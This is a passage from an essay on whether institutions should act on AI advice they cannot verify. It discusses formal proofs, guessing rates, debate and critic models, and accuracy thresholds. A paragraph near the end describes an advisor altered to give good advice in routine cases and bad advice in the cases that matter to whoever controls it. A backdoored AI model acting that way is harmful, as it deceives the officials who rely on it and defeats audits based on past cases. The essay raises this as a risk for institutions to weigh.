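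The lists cover other kinds of AI as well as language models, and many entries concern office work. But 166 Department of Veterans Affairs entries support health and medical services, and 170 Department of Justice entries support law enforcement. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for some outcome. Agencies must provide information about pre-deployment testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for these uses. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation are missing some of this information.

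The agencies evidently began using these systems without waiting for a complete, documented audit. Systems with missing paperwork may still have been tested, and agencies may report inconsistently.

A rule change also let agencies remove some systems from the high-impact category. Until 2025, the stricter reporting duties covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, even if they were not its principal basis. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the two years, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Agencies downgraded more than half of the 32 because, they said, the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Wisconsin's courts had drawn a similar line for COMPAS scores. A system can heavily influence a decision without being its principal basis, so some of these systems may need auditing as much as before.

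Adoption has been slower than these totals suggest. Where agencies reported a system's status, nearly 60% of uses were still being piloted or had not been deployed. Brookings attributes the delays to a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. Opacity also contributes to the delays because it makes systems harder to audit. An administrator can trace a surprising result from an ordinary database step by step, but may be unable to do so when an AI system recommends denying someone a benefit.

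*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, gives similar reasons for the government's slow adoption of AI: scarce talent, slow procurement, old computer systems, disorganized data, legal requirements, and staff who gain little by taking risks. An agency that could audit its AI tools would still face all of these obstacles.

### When the output includes reasons

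Officials who neglected earlier tools may rely too much on an AI advisor that gives written reasons. An official who fears having to defend an unexplained score can copy the advisor's explanation into the file. If that is enough to satisfy a disciplinary hearing, the official may stop checking individual cases, and would then probably not notice if the advisor became less accurate.

Fluent reasons can also make an advisor seem better than it is, as explanations often did in the experiments. The participants in those experiments were not officials with a case file and a supervisor, so the size of the effect in an institution is uncertain.

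Some reasons are easy to verify. If an advisor cites a court ruling, a clerk can check in minutes whether it exists. It takes longer to read the ruling and decide whether it supports the argument, and longer still to find any contrary rulings the advisor left out. A memo full of citations can look well researched to a busy judge even if nobody has checked that the rulings exist.

### Where models have improved fastest

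Whether better advice is harder to check depends on the task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Their first tests of open-ended research had leading AI agents produce papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On METR's original tasks, that length doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. One was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the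 models' designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way developers train models helps explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards its successes. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take a long time to appear.

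Models have therefore made much of their progress on problems whose answers are easy to check, which counts against the claim that advice always gets harder to check as advisors become more capable. In the open-ended tests, experts could still recognize poor work, so an institution that refused such work would have lost little. The pessimistic argument is strongest when the advice is better than an expert's and concerns a question that nobody can settle quickly. Nobody knows how soon such advice will be common, because it is unclear how far progress on easily checked tasks carries over to other tasks.

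The table compares the checks available for several kinds of advice.

| Advice | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that a program cannot crash | A proof-checking program tests every step | Whether the proof concerns the right property of the right program |
| A legal argument with citations | A clerk reads the cited rulings | Whether other rulings point the other way |
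| A plan for an air strike | Staff compare it with available aircraft, fuel and weapons | How the enemy will respond |
| A forecast that a child will come to harm | A caseworker compares the stated facts with the file | Whether the child will come to harm |

### Proofs that need no trust in the model

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input of a given kind, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Until recently, verification took experts years, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

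The proofs cover 239 small programs that developers had written to test the libraries with automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. The guarantee holds for one type of processor and a simplified description of the operating system. A library may also have other bugs that the test programs never reach.

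Readers can accept these results without trusting Claude, because a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly.

Such a check takes little effort even when the proof is far too long for anyone to read. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of proof, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify. The theorem is one sentence long, so a reader can easily confirm that Claude proved the right statement.

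The desired properties of software take much longer to state. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents from Google DeepMind to prove that the software behind the Signal messaging service has several security properties. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define those properties and describe how the processor works. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those lines in 260 hours, but reading the proofs would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

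*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that specializes in verification, warns that a proof checker cannot tell whether the mathematical description matches the actual program or whether the stated property is what people want. If an AI model writes the description, the property and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, a valid proof may show nothing useful.

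In one example, researchers tested a program that translates ordinary mathematics into a form a proof checker can read. They gave it a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The program's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable and a proof checker would have accepted the proof.

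Similar errors are common in larger tasks. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. A developer can catch some mismatches by comparing the outputs of the description and the original program on the same inputs, but this does not prove that the two always agree.

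Proofs of this kind could have helped in a few of the earlier cases. If New York's medical examiner had required a proof that its DNA software followed the published method, the undisclosed function that dropped data would have made that proof impossible. In Houston, a proof could have shown that the software calculated teachers' scores by its stated method, though not that the district had supplied the right data. It also could not have shown that the scores measured good teaching. Most decisions in the case records depend on forecasts or similar judgments, which no proof can settle.

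### Advisors that guess

When answers cannot be checked automatically, an advisor is more useful if it declines to answer instead of guessing. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that this Google model answered 58% of a set of factual questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it would give 58 right answers and about 5 wrong ones and decline the other 37, so about 93% of the answers it gave would be right.

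Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both guessed at a rate of 50%. A model that knew as much as Gemini 4 Carbon but guessed at that rate would give 79 answers, 21 of them wrong (73% accuracy), and the user would see no sign of which ones were wrong.

More capable models do not always guess less. Gemini 4 Argon scored nine points lower than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index and knew fewer answers (48%), but its guessing rate was only 4%. About 4% of the answers Argon gave would be wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, but the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the newer model's guessing rate as 59%.

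These rates come from factual questions, so they cannot be applied directly to advice about a patient or a military plan. But they suggest that an institution choosing an advisor should consider how often the advisor declines to answer, as well as how often it answers correctly. An advisor that declines when it would have been wrong reduces the checking its users have to do. McLaughlin and Spiess made a related proposal that risk-score algorithms give no recommendation when they are least certain.

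### Debate, criticism and answers that are easier to follow

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge advice from advisors who know more about the subject than they do. One is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Researchers hope the models will narrow a large question to a small one that the judge can settle. For example, one model might recommend an air strike plan and the other might object that the aircraft will run out of fuel. If the first replies that a tanker will refuel them, the judge can look up the tanker's schedule without evaluating the whole plan.

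Debate between models works only if it ends at a claim the judge can verify. If the models disagree about whether the enemy will retreat, the judge has to decide whose account sounds more likely, and the more persuasive model may be wrong. A debate over whether a particular child will come to harm would often end the same way, although it might bring up a fact in the file that the caseworker had missed.

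A model trained as a critic looks for errors in another model's answers and points them out to a person. Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. If a critic flags 9 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, staff can check just those 27 in four and a half hours, but they will miss one wrong answer. A third of the critic's flags are correct. If its precision were as low as that of the sepsis alerts, staff might learn to ignore it too. A specific objection helps more than a general warning because it gives the reader something to look up.

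Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. In one version, training rewards the model for correct answers that a smaller model accepts. Another model learns to write convincing wrong answers, and the smaller model learns to reject them. The aim is to make answers easier for people to check too. This training may reduce accuracy if the strong model must give up methods the checker can't follow. It also requires questions whose answers the trainers already know, so good training results do not guarantee that the method works on questions nobody can answer.

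AI judges would save staff time, but they make mistakes of their own. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in software specifications written by other models. The models METR tested were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task similar to judging a debate.

All these methods aim to make a check easier or more likely to be conclusive. An institution could test a critic with a randomized comparison like the one Urbanside could have run on its bone-age tool. The test would need past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the advisor was wrong. The critic should also help staff reject those wrong answers, so it would not be enough to show that staff agree with the advisor more often.

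### Losing good advice and acting on bad advice

How accurate an AI advisor must be before an institution follows advice it cannot check depends on whether following bad advice or rejecting good advice does more harm. A single threshold for all AI advice would therefore be too strict for some decisions or too lax for others. Suppose that approving a bad air strike is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Leaving blame aside, a commander who disagrees with an advisor's recommendation to strike should follow it only if the advisor is right in more than 95% of such disagreements. Now suppose an advisor recommends offering a family voluntary help, and that failing to help a family in need is four times as harmful as making an unnecessary offer. The agency should then follow the advice even if it is right only a little more than 20% of the time.

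Vaintrob worries most about slow adoption. If companies use advanced AI and the government does not, officials may be unable to understand or regulate what the companies are doing. Delay may also mean that a crisis later forces agencies to adopt systems quickly, with less time for testing or security. Gradual adoption would let agencies train staff and learn from small failures. In case that doesn't happen, Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of experts who could join the government in an emergency, along with safeguards simple enough to stay in place during one.

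The warning about haste is persuasive, but agencies can adopt AI early without learning to check it. Federal agencies added many new uses between 2024 and 2025 while leaving out much of the required risk information. If they continue, they may enter a crisis with many AI systems and little knowledge of how well each one works. Vaintrob also recommends testing before deployment and more technical staff, which would do more to prevent a bad rush than adding more systems would.

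The case for refusal rests on a risk that few of the earlier tools posed. Vaintrob acknowledges that whoever controls a government's AI systems might shape their behavior to serve a particular agenda, in ways that are hard to detect. An audit of past cases is reliable only if the tool keeps behaving as it did in the test. Someone could alter an advisor to give good advice in thousands of routine cases and bad advice in the few that mattered to them. One reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the essay needed a fuller discussion of such downsides, including government dependence on AI. An agency that has kept people who can do the work without an advisor can stop using it if something goes wrong.

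Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy time to shape a technology's effects, but they object when keeping things as they are becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The case records suggest that the two can be told apart by whether any evidence would change the institution's decision. Houston's school district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not independently test or challenge, so a testable score would have met the objection. Amsterdam's officials said in advance that they would judge their welfare model by its results in a pilot. A refusal works better as a safeguard if the institution names the evidence that would reverse it.

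An institution can often collect that evidence without taking much risk. A child welfare agency could run an AI advisor silently before using it, as Duke's hospital did with its sepsis model. The agency would learn more from a larger number of cases. An advisor that is right in only 95% of disagreements has about a 5% chance of being right in 59 in a row, so an institution that needs better than 95% accuracy would want at least 59 disagreements with known outcomes and no errors.

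A large county could collect that many disagreements fairly quickly, though it might wait two years for the outcomes. An air defense force might not collect that many in an entire war, since American Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003. An advisor that was right only 72% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all nine right. The pessimistic argument is therefore more convincing for rare decisions than for high-stakes decisions in general, because an institution that seldom faces a decision has few chances to learn whether the advice is good.
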